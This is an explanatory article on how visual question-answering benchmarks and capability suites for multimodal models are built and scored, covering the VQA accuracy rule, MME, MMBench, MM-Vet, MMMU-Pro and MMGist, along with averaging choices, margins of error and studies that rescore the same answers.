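# What visual question-answering benchmarks and capability suites show about multimodal models

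## What a visual question-answering benchmark is and how it is scored

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text and answers in text. Someone can give it a photograph of a street and ask what the sign on the corner says, or a chart and ask in which year sales peaked. Most of these systems join a vision encoder to a language model, as Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues explain in *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024). The encoder converts the image into a sequence of numerical codes, which the system places alongside the codes for the words of the question. The language model then uses the combined sequence to produce its answer one fragment at a time. The largest developers now tend to train a single network on images and text together, according to Li, Wu and colleagues in *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (2025).

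Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. A VQA benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for marking responses. Each item consists of an image, a question about it and a reference answer, which the rule treats as correct. Researchers run a model on every item, mark each response and report the average mark as the model's accuracy.

For years the field ranked models by that one figure. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) charted it as a measure of progress, using results from the VQA Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2016. Since 2023 many evaluators have moved to capability suites, benchmarks that sort their items by skill (reading text, counting, judging positions) and report a score for each. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from either kind of score, and much of the disagreement stems from choices the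 makers of the first large VQA benchmark made in 2015.

### The 2015 dataset and its successors

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) uses 204,721 photographs from Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each. It also includes 50,000 clip-art scenes for researchers who want to study reasoning without the difficulty of recognising things in real photographs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote three questions for each image. Their instructions were to stump an imaginary smart robot that could already name objects, places and expressions, using questions that any human could easily answer while looking at the scene. The dataset has more than 760,000 questions, including "How many slices of pizza are there?" and "Does this person have 20/20 vision?"

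Ten other workers answered each question, with instructions to give a brief phrase and leave out their opinions. For the photographs, 89.32% of the answers are one word, 6.91% are two words and 2.74% are three. Workers answered about 38% of the questions with "yes" or "no" and another 12% with a number, so about half of the nominally open-ended questions have answers from a small set.

The best-known successor is VQA v2, which pairs most questions with two similar images that have different answers (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016, *Making the V in VQA Matter*). For *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) used software instead of crowdworkers to generate 22 million questions from structured descriptions of the objects and relations in 113,000 photographs, then drew from them a balanced set of 1.7 million. *OK-VQA*, by Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019), has 14,055 questions that need knowledge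 from outside the picture, such as which American president people associate with a teddy bear. TextVQA, which Singh, Natarajan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards VQA Models That Can Read*, has 45,336 questions about images that contain writing, for example on signs, labels or screens.

### The VQA scoring rule

The 2015 team collected ten answers because people looking at the same picture often give different ones, and several may be right. Their rule turns that spread into partial credit:

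accuracy = min(number of annotators who gave that answer / 3, 1)

A response that matches three or more of the ten annotators' answers earns full marks, one that matches two earns two thirds, and one that matches none earns zero. The official version applies this formula to every possible group of nine annotators and averages the ten results. This is meant to allow a fair comparison with people, since an annotator's answer can be scored only against the other nine.

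Suppose the image shows a bathroom and the question is "What color is the toilet?" Six annotators say "white", three say "cream" and one says "off-white".

| Response | Annotators who gave it | Simple formula | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "white" | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "cream" | 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| "off-white" | 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| "The toilet is white." | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

"White" scores 1 in every group because at least five of the annotators who gave it remain, whichever annotator is left out. "Cream" scores 1 in the seven groups that include all three annotators who gave it and 2/3 in the three groups that are missing one of them, so its average is (7 × 1 + 3 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.9. Only one annotator gave "off-white", so it scores 1/3 in nine groups and zero in the group without that annotator, for an average of 0.3. An answer therefore needs four matching annotators to get full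 marks under the official version.

The full sentence, "The toilet is white", scores zero in every group of nine for a different reason. The formula counts annotators who typed the same string of characters as the model, and none of them typed that sentence. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the official description of the scoring, the evaluation software first puts everything in lower case, deletes full stops and articles, turns number words into digits, repairs missing apostrophes and replaces most other punctuation with spaces. That leaves "toilet is white", which still does not match "white". The sentence therefore gets nothing even though it agrees with the majority of the annotators, while "off-white", which only one of them chose, gets 0.3.

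The rule can also be too generous. If five annotators say "yes" and five say "no", either answer earns full marks. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), an early review of the field's datasets, objected to this and reported that a program answering "yes" to every yes/no question would score 71% on those questions. The score is that high partly because about 59% of the yes/no answers are "yes", and partly because an answer can earn full marks without a majority of annotators giving it.

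People do not reach 100% under the rule either. Agrawal and colleagues put human accuracy on the photographs at 83.30% overall, with 95.77% on yes/no questions but 72.67% on those whose answer is neither yes, no nor a number. They suspected this was partly because string comparison counts synonyms and plurals as disagreement. The human figure is therefore a poor upper limit, because a model can exceed it by learning which wording most annotators prefer, without recognizing anything in the picture that a person would miss.

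### Exact matching, multiple choice and judge models

The VQA rule is a form of exact matching, which compares the words of a response with the words of a reference answer. The 2015 team rejected softer measures of similarity because software that scores how closely words are related tends to rate "left" and "right" as similar, and a test of vision has to distinguish them. Exact matching remains the default well beyond VQA. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, including models that take images, and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring and 40.7% used nothing else.

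Some evaluators use a looser comparison. For its test of reading text in images, *FlagEvalMM* (2025), a software framework for running many benchmarks at once, counts a response as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. If the reference answer were "white", this rule would accept "The toilet is white", but also "The toilet is off-white" and "The toilet is not white". It is therefore much better suited to tasks where the model only has to copy out a string than to questions about colour.

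Multiple choice avoids the problem of wording. The model picks one of several listed options, and software checks it against the stored answer. The 2015 dataset included a multiple-choice version with 18 options per question: the most common human answer, plausible wrong answers from people who had not seen the image, the ten most popular answers in the whole dataset, and random answers to fill the rest. The team's best model scored 63.09% in this format and 58.16% without the options. Newer benchmarks usually offer far fewer options, and random guessing among four scores 25% on average. Li and colleagues note in their survey that language models sometimes pick the right option more often than chance even without the question. They nonetheless find that most benchmarks for vision-language models use multiple-choice or yes/no questions, because these are the easiest to score.

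The remaining method uses another model, the judge model, to determine whether a response is correct, given the question and the reference answer. This is called semantic matching because it compares meaning rather than spelling, so a competent judge would accept "The toilet is white." Laurençon and colleagues describe one such method, LAVE, as a way to stop a benchmark's preferred answer style from determining the score. According to Li and colleagues, judge models agree with human markers better than other automatic methods do, but their verdicts can change when a developer updates the judge or someone rewords its instructions. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used a judge model.

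### From a score to a claim

People use VQA benchmark scores to support broad claims, such as "this model understands images" or "this model understands them better than that one". The score itself measures how often a model's output matches ten answers typed by crowdworkers. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim that someone makes from it. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly, so tests have to measure them indirectly.

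Bean and colleagues break the inference into four stages: a phenomenon of interest, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. For VQA, the phenomenon is understanding images, the task is answering short questions about everyday photographs, and the metric is agreement with annotators. The claim can be wrong even if every calculation is right, because the task may leave out most of what "understanding" covers or the metric may respond to something else. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, points out that a benchmark can return the same score each time it is run and still cover too little of what it is supposed to measure. Only 53.4% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

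Critics of VQA scores think the inference from a model's score to its understanding of images fails at several stages. If they are right, a model could score well while understanding images poorly, or the reverse. Hudson and Manning wrote in 2019 that early benchmarks had produced "an inflated sense of the state of scene understanding". The criticism of each stage needs different evidence.

One problem with the scoring is that exact matching can reject a correct answer because of its wording, which gives an advantage to models trained on the benchmark's terse style. Laurençon and colleagues point out that the large general models GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 Ultra scored 77.2 and 77.8 on VQA v2, while moondream2, a far smaller model trained on some of the benchmark's practice questions, scored 79.4.

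VQA questions test recognition, counting, reading and common sense in whatever proportions the question writers happened to produce, so a single average score doesn't show which of these a model can do. In *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, Kafle and Kanan (2017) concluded that scores were inflated and that the easier questions mostly determined them. Marino and colleagues looked at 10,000 VQA questions for which workers had estimated how old a person must be to answer, and found that a child of ten or younger could answer more than 78% of them. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026), a study of how skill with text carries over to images, still combines 35 benchmarks on science puzzles, documents, hallucination and general questions into one average accuracy.

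A more serious criticism is that models may not need the image to answer the questions. Goyal and colleagues found that, in the 2015 data, answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87%. They created VQA v2 to address this, but the concern remains. *MIBench* (2026) argues that existing tests cannot separate what a model took from the image, what it took from the text and what required both.

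Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Test items, or close copies of them, can end up in training data, which researchers call contamination. A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that nearly all current models solve it and its scores no longer distinguish them. *FlagEvalMM* gives both as reasons for choosing recent test sets over established ones.

Finally, a model can score well on a benchmark without being useful to the people it is meant to help. The 2015 paper named visually impaired people as likely users, and Singh and colleagues cite research in which up to 21% of the questions such people asked about their surroundings involved reading text, such as an oven's temperature setting. Standard VQA datasets had few of these questions because the sighted workers who wrote them had no need to ask them, so a model could rise in the rankings for years without learning to answer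 them.

Short, fixed answers are easier to score than captions, which were the obvious alternative in 2015. Automatic scores for captions agreed poorly with human judgement, and Agrawal and colleagues wanted a task that was hard for machines but easy to mark. Software can grade hundreds of thousands of short answers for almost nothing, and two laboratories that grade the same responses get the same result. Because most benchmarks are public, outsiders can check a developer's figures, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, though it questions what such figures mean. The 2015 team expected entrants to tune their models to the test, so they kept the results on one portion of it private and treated a large difference between a model's public and private scores as a warning sign.

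Defenders can also respond to the objection that models can guess answers without the image. Hudson and Manning argue that an educated guess is a legitimate strategy when information is short, and that people rely on it as much as machines do. They think the remedy is a better-balanced test, and they kept short, checkable answers when they built one. A critic can accept all this and still deny that the scores show understanding, since a test can be inexpensive and repeatable without being valid. But the critics also depend on fixed answers. Goyal and colleagues exposed the weakness of the 2015 data by comparing the same models' results on the old and new images, and this comparison was meaningful only because both sets of results were scored by the same rule.

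## How capability suites divide and grade visual skills

In 2023 developers released many models that joined a vision encoder to a large language model, and scores on benchmarks such as VQA v2 became harder to interpret. These models wrote full sentences, explained visual jokes and solved equations photographed on a blackboard, while the benchmarks were still designed for answers of one or two words. Researchers often illustrated the new abilities with a few chosen examples, which gave no basis for comparing models. Between June and August 2023 four teams published capability suites as an alternative.

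Four teams raised somewhat different objections to existing ways of testing models. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *MMBench*, objected that exact matching marks "bicycle" wrong when the reference answer is "bike", and that a single accuracy figure gives developers little idea of what to improve. Human graders can accept different wordings, but they are expensive and another group may grade differently. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MME*, worried that models might already have seen public test sets, which nobody could rule out because developers no longer trained on the same datasets. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SEED-Bench*, considered suites of fewer than 3,000 items too small to give stable results. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *MM-Vet*, argued that older benchmarks tested only one or two abilities at a time, while the most impressive tasks required several at once.

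| Suite | Skills | Items | Source of images | Answer format | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 14 subtasks: 10 perception, 4 cognition | 2,374 questions on 1,187 images | Public datasets, new photographs, generated pictures | Yes or no | Sum of subtask scores |
| MMBench | 20, in a three-level tree | 3,217 | About 80% internet, the rest public datasets | Two to four options | Accuracy over all items |
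| SEED-Bench | 12: 9 for images, 3 for video | 19,242 | A large set of captioned web images, three video datasets | Four options | Accuracy over all items |
| MM-Vet | 6, in 16 combinations | 218 | Mostly the internet | Free text | Average grade from a judge model |

These counts depend on the version. The MMBench row describes a revision from April 2024, and the 2023 original had 2,974 items. For MME, the SEED-Bench paper lists 2,194 questions and *A Survey on Benchmarks of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) lists about 1,500. Two scores reported for the same suite may therefore come from different tests.

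### The four designs of 2023

MME has the simplest answers. Each image comes with two questions, one with the correct answer "yes" and one with "no", and both end with an instruction to reply with one of those words. The perception subtasks cover the presence, number, position and colour of objects; the recognition of film posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks; and reading text. The cognition subtasks cover everyday reasoning, arithmetic, translation from Chinese and reading computer code. Some images came from public datasets, but Fu and colleagues wrote all the questions, so a model that had seen a picture in training would still face a new question. They also tried multiple choice, but found that the models of the time might not be able to follow the more complex instructions.

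Each subtask score is the sum of two percentages, so the maximum is 200. The first is ordinary accuracy over single questions. The second, called accuracy+, is the percentage of images for which the model answers both questions correctly. Random guessing earns 50 + 25 = 75 points, and answering "yes" to everything earns 50 + 0 = 50. One early model, mPLUG-Owl, scored exactly 50% and 0% on counting, which is what a model gets by giving the same answer to both questions about each image. Ordinary accuracy alone would not have distinguished it from random guessing.

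MME adds up the subtask scores, for a maximum of 2,000 in perception and 800 in cognition. Each subtask has equal weight, even though text reading has 20 images and landmark recognition has 200. A model that gets both questions about an image right instead of both wrong gains 10 points if it is a text image and 1 point if it is a landmark image.

A sub-score can also reflect a developer's policy. In the original results, GPT-4V scored zero on celebrities, far below chance, probably because it refused to answer. When Liu and colleagues examined refusals on MMBench, 74% of the questions GPT-4V declined were about celebrities. GPT-4V came tenth on perception with 1,409 points, but it would have come second if it had earned 160 points on the celebrity subtask, a score that seven other models beat.

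MMBench arranges its skills in a tree. The first level separates perception from reasoning, the second has six groups and the third has 20 individual skills:

- **Coarse perception:** the style, scene, mood, quality and topic of a whole image.
- **Fine-grained perception of one object:** location, attributes, identity (celebrities and landmarks) and text.
- **Fine-grained perception across objects:** relative position, comparison of attributes, and human actions.
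- **Attribute reasoning:** an object's physical properties, its function, or a person's likely occupation.
- **Relation reasoning:** social, physical and natural relations, such as predator and prey.
- **Logic reasoning:** interpreting charts, tables or code, and predicting what will happen next.

The team wrote 10 to 20 example questions for each skill, and student volunteers then expanded the set, mostly with material from the internet. Every skill has at least 125 items. The team published the reference answers for 40% of the items and kept the rest private, so developers have to submit their models' answers to a server for marking. The whole suite is also available in Chinese translation, so researchers can compare a model's results on the same questions in two languages.

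Many models answered MMBench's multiple-choice questions in sentences instead of giving a letter. The marking software searches each reply for a letter and, if it finds none, uses GPT-4 to match the reply to an option. In a sample of about 420 such replies, GPT-4 chose the same option as human volunteers 91.5% of the time. MMBench then applies circular evaluation, which repeats each question several times with the options rotated and gives credit only if every answer is right.

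SEED-Bench is about six times larger because models wrote most of the questions. For the image items, the team used software to caption pictures, detect and outline objects, identify their attributes and read text. The team gave the results to ChatGPT or GPT-4, which wrote questions for a particular skill, each with one correct option and three plausible wrong ones. The team discarded the 5.52% of questions that three language models all answered correctly without the image. Human annotators then answered the remaining questions, assigned each to one skill and rejected any with no correct option or more than one. For the video items, the correct answers came from existing human annotations, and ChatGPT wrote only the wrong options.

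The nine image skills are scene understanding, object identity, object attributes, object location, object counting, spatial relations, interactions, visual reasoning and text recognition. The video skills are recognising an action, predicting the next one and putting the steps of a procedure in order. The evaluation software calculates how likely the model is to generate each option's text and takes the most likely option as its answer. The model does not have to name an option, so this works even with models that do not follow instructions. One drawback of the large scale is that questions about still images can only concern what the captioning and detection software picked up, so a detail that all those tools missed is unlikely to appear in the test.

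Yu and colleagues took almost the opposite approach with MM-Vet, which has 218 questions about 200 images. They imagined a shopping trip in which someone checks the time on a phone, finds an unfamiliar shop, compares two discounts on milk and describes a film poster, and derived six skills from it: recognition, knowledge, reading text, spatial awareness, language generation and arithmetic. Most questions require more than one skill. To answer "What will the girl on the right write on the board?", a model has to recognise the children, locate the girl on the right, read the sum on the board and calculate the result.

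A judge model, GPT-4, sees the question, the reference answer and the model's response, along with seven graded examples, and gives a mark between 0 and 1 in steps of a tenth. If the reference answer to an equation is "−1 and −5", a response of "−1" earns 0.5. The overall score and the score for a skill *c* are simple averages:

S = (sum of marks on all N items / N) × 100%

S_c = (sum of marks on the items that need skill c / number of those items) × 100%

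Each question counts towards every skill it needs, so the skills' shares of the suite add up to more than 100%. To check GPT-4's grading, the team had people grade one system's answers to 138 questions with objective answers. GPT-4's marks differed from theirs by 0.042 on average, compared with 0.273 for a keyword-matching program. This result is encouraging, but the check covered only one system and left out questions without objective answers, on which human graders would be most likely to disagree.

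### Suites that follow school subjects

Other suites sort questions by academic subject. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,550 college-level questions in six disciplines, divided into 30 subjects and 183 subfields. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, likens it to a "qualifying exam". To choose the subjects, the MMMU team went through common university majors and kept those in which images regularly carry useful information. It left out law and linguistics because it could not find enough suitable questions. More than 50 students then gathered questions from textbooks and online sources or wrote their own. They preferred questions whose answers were not printed beside them, to reduce the risk of contamination.

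About 94% of the items in MMMU are multiple choice, and the rest have short open answers. The images include photographs, diagrams, medical scans, sheet music and chemical structures. The benchmark has 150 items that serve as worked examples for models, 900 for validation and 10,500 for the main test. Ninety final-year students, three for each subject, answered the validation items and could use their textbooks. They scored between 76.2% and 88.6%, while GPT-4V scored 55.7% on the main test in 2023.

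Subject scores are easy to relate to a use, since someone who needs help with medical images can look at the medical score. They are less helpful for finding out why a model made a mistake. A chemistry question may require a model to read a label, recognise a structure and recall a reaction, and a wrong answer does not show which step failed. To find the causes of GPT-4V's errors, Yue and colleagues had to analyse a sample of 150, and they attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to reasoning.

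Some of the same researchers later built a harder version, which Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, describe in three steps:

1. Four language models tried each question ten times without the image. The team dropped a question if at least three of them got it right more than five times, then sampled 1,800 of those left, 60 per subject.
2. The team increased the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o generated the new options, another model filtered them and people reviewed them twice. Reviewers also removed 70 questions with a weak connection to their images, leaving 1,730.
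3. Annotators made a second copy of every question as a photograph or screenshot, with the wording and options inside the picture.

The final MMMU-Pro score is the average of the scores on the ten-option format and the screenshot format. In 2024 GPT-4o scored 69.1% on the MMMU validation items, 64.7% on the filtered questions with their original options, 54.0% with up to ten options and 49.7% on the screenshots. Averaging the last two gives an MMMU-Pro score of 51.85%.

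Adding options caused the largest fall, 10.7 points, and lower odds of guessing correctly can explain roughly half of it. Random choice scores 24.9% with the original options, so if GPT-4o either knew an answer or chose at random, its score of 64.7% implies that it knew about 53% of the answers. With the longer lists, random choice scores 12.8%, and the same knowledge would give about 59%. The remaining 5 points of the fall suggest that the original wrong options were too easy to rule out.

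The screenshots also changed what the test measures. VILA-1.5-40B, an open model, fell from 35.9% to 14.1%, barely above chance, when questions with the same content were presented as screenshots. Its knowledge of economics and biology was the same in both formats, so the drop must come from how it handled text inside a picture. The human scores for MMMU-Pro do not show how hard the new format is, because the team estimated them from the students' earlier answers and did not test people again.

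Researchers still use several of these suites. *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026), a study of an alternative design for vision-language models, includes MME, MMBench and MMMU among its tests.

### What a profile adds to an average

Recent results from Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, show how much a single average can leave out. They selected 7,262 items from 18 existing benchmarks, after removing those they considered uninformative or faulty, and grouped them into seven skills. In June 2026 they published scores for 27 models, of which these are five:

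| Skill | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 61.2 | 41.5 | 46.1 | 44.6 | 36.8 |
| Expert knowledge | 70.2 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 54.9 | 49.2 |
| Visual logic | 40.4 | 27.2 | 25.8 | 22.4 | 24.4 |
| Visual perception | 75.4 | 62.4 | 58.5 | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| Diagrams and text | 82.3 | 73.4 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 54.4 |
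| Spatial understanding | 79.7 | 68.2 | 63.6 | 58.2 | 60.5 |
| Medical | 58.0 | 41.8 | 46.6 | 37.5 | 37.2 |
| **Average by skill** | **66.8** | **52.7** | **51.4** | **47.2** | **45.0** |
| **Average by item** | **68.0** | **51.5** | **52.9** | **46.5** | **44.2** |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest average, 66.8, but its scores range from 82.3 on diagrams and text to 40.4 on visual logic. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a higher average than OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, 47.2 to 45.0, but scores lower on visual logic, perception and spatial understanding. Its lead comes almost entirely from science, expert knowledge, and diagrams and text. A buyer who needs a model to judge where objects are in a room therefore has reason to try GPT-5-Mini first.

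Profiles can also show which skills a change improves, which an average can hide. Yuan and colleagues ran five models at low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, which control how much a model works through a problem before answering. The average score rose from 50.1 at the low setting to 53.9 at the high setting. Scores in science and mathematics rose from 38.9 to 49.1, while visual perception rose only from 59.2 to 60.7. Yuan and colleagues conclude that how well models encode images, rather than how long they reason, limits their perception scores.

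Comparing two skills within one model is riskier, because the items may differ in difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lowest score is 40.4, on visual logic, but that is also the highest visual logic score among the 27 models, which average 22.5. Yuan and colleagues interpret the low scores as a general weakness in visual reasoning. That may be right, but some of the items come from ZeroBench, whose makers set out to write questions that current models could not answer. Deliberately hard questions would produce low scores on any skill. Human results on the same items, like those for MMMU, would help distinguish a weakness in the models from the difficulty of the test.

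### Averaging by skill or by item

There are two common ways to combine sub-scores. An average by skill adds them up and divides by the number of skills, so each counts equally. For GPT-5 this gives:

(46.1 + 60.9 + 25.8 + 58.5 + 58.6 + 63.6 + 46.6) / 7 = 360.1 / 7 = 51.4

An average by item is the share of all items answered correctly, so a skill with twice as many items has twice the weight. On the same answers, GPT-5 trails Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 51.4 to 52.7 when scores are averaged by skill, but leads 52.9 to 51.5 when they are averaged by item.

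The reversal is possible because the two models have different strengths. GPT-5 leads in science, expert knowledge and medicine, while Flash Lite leads in the other four skills and has an advantage of almost 15 points on diagrams and text. Suppose a suite had twice as many items in each of GPT-5's three strong areas as in each of the others. GPT-5's average by item would then be:

(2 × (46.1 + 60.9 + 46.6) + 25.8 + 58.5 + 58.6 + 63.6) / 10 = 51.4

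The same calculation for Flash Lite gives 50.6. The two methods rank all 27 models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. The choice of method matters mainly for models with similar scores, which are often the ones buyers and developers want to compare.

When a suite averages by item, a skill with few items can have almost no effect on the overall score. Text recognition has 85 of SEED-Bench's 19,242 items, so a model that got them all wrong would lose at most 0.44 points overall. In MME, reading text is worth a tenth of the perception score, even though it is tested on just 20 images. Neither weighting is based on how much reading text matters to a particular user, who would do better to choose weights that suit the task.

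### Who draws up the list of skills

The researchers who build capability suites choose the skills in different ways. MMBench starts from a distinction between perception and reasoning, MM-Vet from an imagined shopping trip, and MMMU from a list of university majors. MMGist's seven skills group existing benchmarks. As a result, the same ability can appear under different names. Counting is a separate skill in MME and SEED-Bench, but it is part of object localisation in MMBench, recognition in MM-Vet, and spatial understanding in MMGist, where one of that skill's two source benchmarks is a counting test. A model that counts badly would therefore get a lower "spatial" score in MMGist and a lower "recognition" score in MM-Vet.

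The boundary between perception and knowledge is just as uncertain. Both MME and MMBench classify naming a celebrity as perception, although Fu and colleagues acknowledge that MME's poster, celebrity and landmark questions mainly test what a model knows.

A suite's list of skills can also go out of date. MM-Vet originally allowed one image per question because most models could accept only one. *MM-Vet v2* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) expanded the suite to 517 questions and added a seventh skill, understanding sequences of images and text. Two open models, CogVLM-Chat and IXC2-VL-7B, had scored 52.6 and 52.3 on the original suite, but they scored 33.8 and 5.2 on the new skill. The original results had not shown this difference because a suite can reveal weaknesses only in the skills it tests.

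Designers then have to decide whether an item may belong to more than one skill. SEED-Bench and MMBench assign each item to one, which makes the sub-scores easy to add up and explain. But an item can require several skills, and its category may name only the last. A model that misreads the labels on a chart will fail a question about the trend the chart shows, and MMBench will record the failure under logic. Fu and colleagues recognise this dependence in MME when they describe perception as a precondition for cognition.

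Because skills overlap, MM-Vet counts each question under every skill it needs. A single arithmetic mistake therefore also lowers the scores for reading text and spatial awareness when the question needs those skills too. Comparing scores for different combinations of skills can help identify the weak one. If a model does well on questions that need only reading and badly on those that need reading and arithmetic, arithmetic is probably the cause. The comparison requires enough questions in every combination, and MM-Vet has 218 questions spread across 16 combinations. In the original results, GPT-4V scored 100 on questions that needed recognition and reading, and 0 on those that also needed spatial awareness and arithmetic, but the 0 could be based on very few questions. Whether sub-scores measure separate skills at all depends on how they vary from one model to another.

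### How many items a sub-score needs

Any set of test items is a sample of the questions that a designer could have asked about a skill, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* independent items correctly, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives an approximate 95% margin of error. Suppose a model scores 70% on a skill with 50 items. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points, and the margin is about 12.7 points. The model's accuracy on all such questions could plausibly be from 57% to 83%. With 1,000 items, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the margin to 2.8, for a range of 67% to 73%. Twenty times as many items make the estimate only about four and a half times as precise, because the standard error shrinks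 with the square root of the number of items.

| Sub-score | Items | 95% margin at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One subject in MMMU's validation set | 30 | ±16.4 points |
| Worked example | 50 | ±12.7 points |
| Text recognition in SEED-Bench | 85 | ±9.7 points |
| Minimum for a skill in MMBench | 125 | ±8.0 points |
| Worked example | 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| Largest skill in SEED-Bench | 4,649 | ±1.3 points |

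The difference between two models' scores carries the uncertainty of both. If the models answered separate samples of items, the margin of error for the difference would be about 18 points with 50 items each and 4 points with 1,000. In practice, they usually answer the same items and tend to fail on the same hard ones, which makes the comparison more precise. An evaluator needs the item-by-item results to calculate how much more precise it is.

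MMGist has 7,262 items, or about 1,040 for each of its seven skills if they are divided equally. Claude Sonnet 4.6 trails GPT-5-Mini by 1.5 to 2.3 points on visual logic, perception and spatial understanding. With that many items per skill, differences of this size could be due to the choice of questions, unless the item-by-item results show a consistent advantage. The 41.9-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's best and worst sub-scores is far too large to be due to the choice of questions.

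The margin published with a score may leave out sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from the selection of questions. MM-Vet gave GPT-4V's total as 67.7 ± 0.3, but the 0.3 describes how much the total varied when the judge model graded the same answers five times. The sampling error from having only 218 questions is far larger, with a margin of up to about 6 points. In MM-Vet v2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 71.8 to 71.0 in 2024, each with a stated variation of 0.2. With 517 questions, the sampling margin on each score could be nearly 4 points. Repeating the grading, or asking a model the same question eight times as MMGist does, cannot reduce sampling error.

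The formula also assumes that the items are a random sample, which none of these suites has. Students picked questions they could find online, and SEED-Bench's software generated questions about objects it could detect. A larger suite built the same way would have smaller margins of error but would still miss the same kinds of questions. Designers also have to trade the number of questions against the kind they can ask. Yu and colleagues found that crowdworkers struggled to write complex and varied questions, so the researchers wrote or collected the 517 questions in MM-Vet v2 themselves. SEED-Bench has 37 times as many items, but each has to be simple enough for a language model to write from captions and detected objects.

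## Rescoring the same answers under different rules

Adding items reduces sampling error, but not the error from a scoring rule that marks correct answers wrong. To measure that error, researchers can collect a model's answers once and mark them by exact matching, with a judge model and by hand. Because the answers are the same, any difference between the scores comes from the marking. A related experiment changes the answer format, usually by removing the options from multiple-choice questions. The model then has to answer again, so its score may change because the task is harder as well as because the scoring rule is different.

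### Exact matching and human judgement

Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, collected about 22,100 answers that four models gave to questions from VQA v2, OK-VQA and VG-QA, a dataset with one reference answer per question. Five crowdworkers judged each answer using the image and question, without seeing the reference answers. An answer scored 1 if at least four workers accepted it, 0.5 if two or three did, and 0 otherwise.

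The standard VQA rule, which counts annotators who typed the same words, scored 3,601 answers (16.33% of the total) below 0.5 even though at least four of the five workers had accepted them. Only 379 answers (1.72%) that the workers had rejected scored above 0.5.

The researchers then sorted 400 of the wrongly rejected answers by cause. Some had more than one cause, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

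| Cause | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | "Balance" and "pushing" for what a skier's sticks are for | 34.25% |
| More or less detail than the reference | "On the right" and "right" | 27.75% |
| Synonym or near-synonym | "No entry" and "do not enter" | 21.0% |
| Question too broad, or answer too generic | "Many" for the number of sheep | 18.0% |
| Workers' judgement was wrong | | 8.25% |
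| Another form of the same word | "Rectangle" and "rectangular" | 5.75% |
| Broader or narrower category | "Vegetables" and "carrots" | 5.0% |
| Model answered "unknown" | | 3.75% |
| Question could refer to several objects | "Billboard" and "street sign" | 2.0% |

Better text-processing software could handle word forms and some synonyms, but not the largest group, in which the model gave a good answer that none or almost none of the annotators had thought of.

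As an alternative, the team proposed LAVE (LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation). A language model receives the question, the reference answers, the candidate answer and eight worked examples. It writes a short justification and then a rating from 1 to 3, which the software converts to 0, 0.5 or 1. The model is not given the image, and adding a written description of it made almost no difference to the model's overall agreement with people.

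With GPT-3.5 as the judge, LAVE's scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human scores, compared with 0.60 for the VQA rule. BERTScore, a program that measures how similar two texts are, had a correlation of only 0.31, which supports the 2015 team's decision not to use software of this kind. The workers disagreed with one another fairly often, so no automatic method could have matched them perfectly.

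LAVE's advantage depended on which model it was marking. For BLIP-2, which writes relatively free-form answers, LAVE raised the correlation on VG-QA from 0.41 to 0.60. For a version of BLIP with extra training on VG-QA, the VQA rule did slightly better than LAVE on VQA v2, at 0.85 to 0.84. BLIP made more mistakes, which exact matching is good at rejecting. GPT-3.5 sometimes accepted them, for example "sink" as the answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" Switching to a judge model therefore reduces wrongful rejections but adds some wrongful acceptances.

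Rejecting correct answers has become a bigger problem as models have started to write longer ones. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that *VQA*'s official scoring code gave GPT-4o 32% on VQA v2, although the instructions had asked for short words or phrases where possible. After people corrected the marking, the score was 88%. The same paper attributes about 66% of GPT-4o's marked errors to the scoring, which would imply a corrected score of about 77% rather than 88%. On either figure, the official code missed more than half of the model's correct answers.

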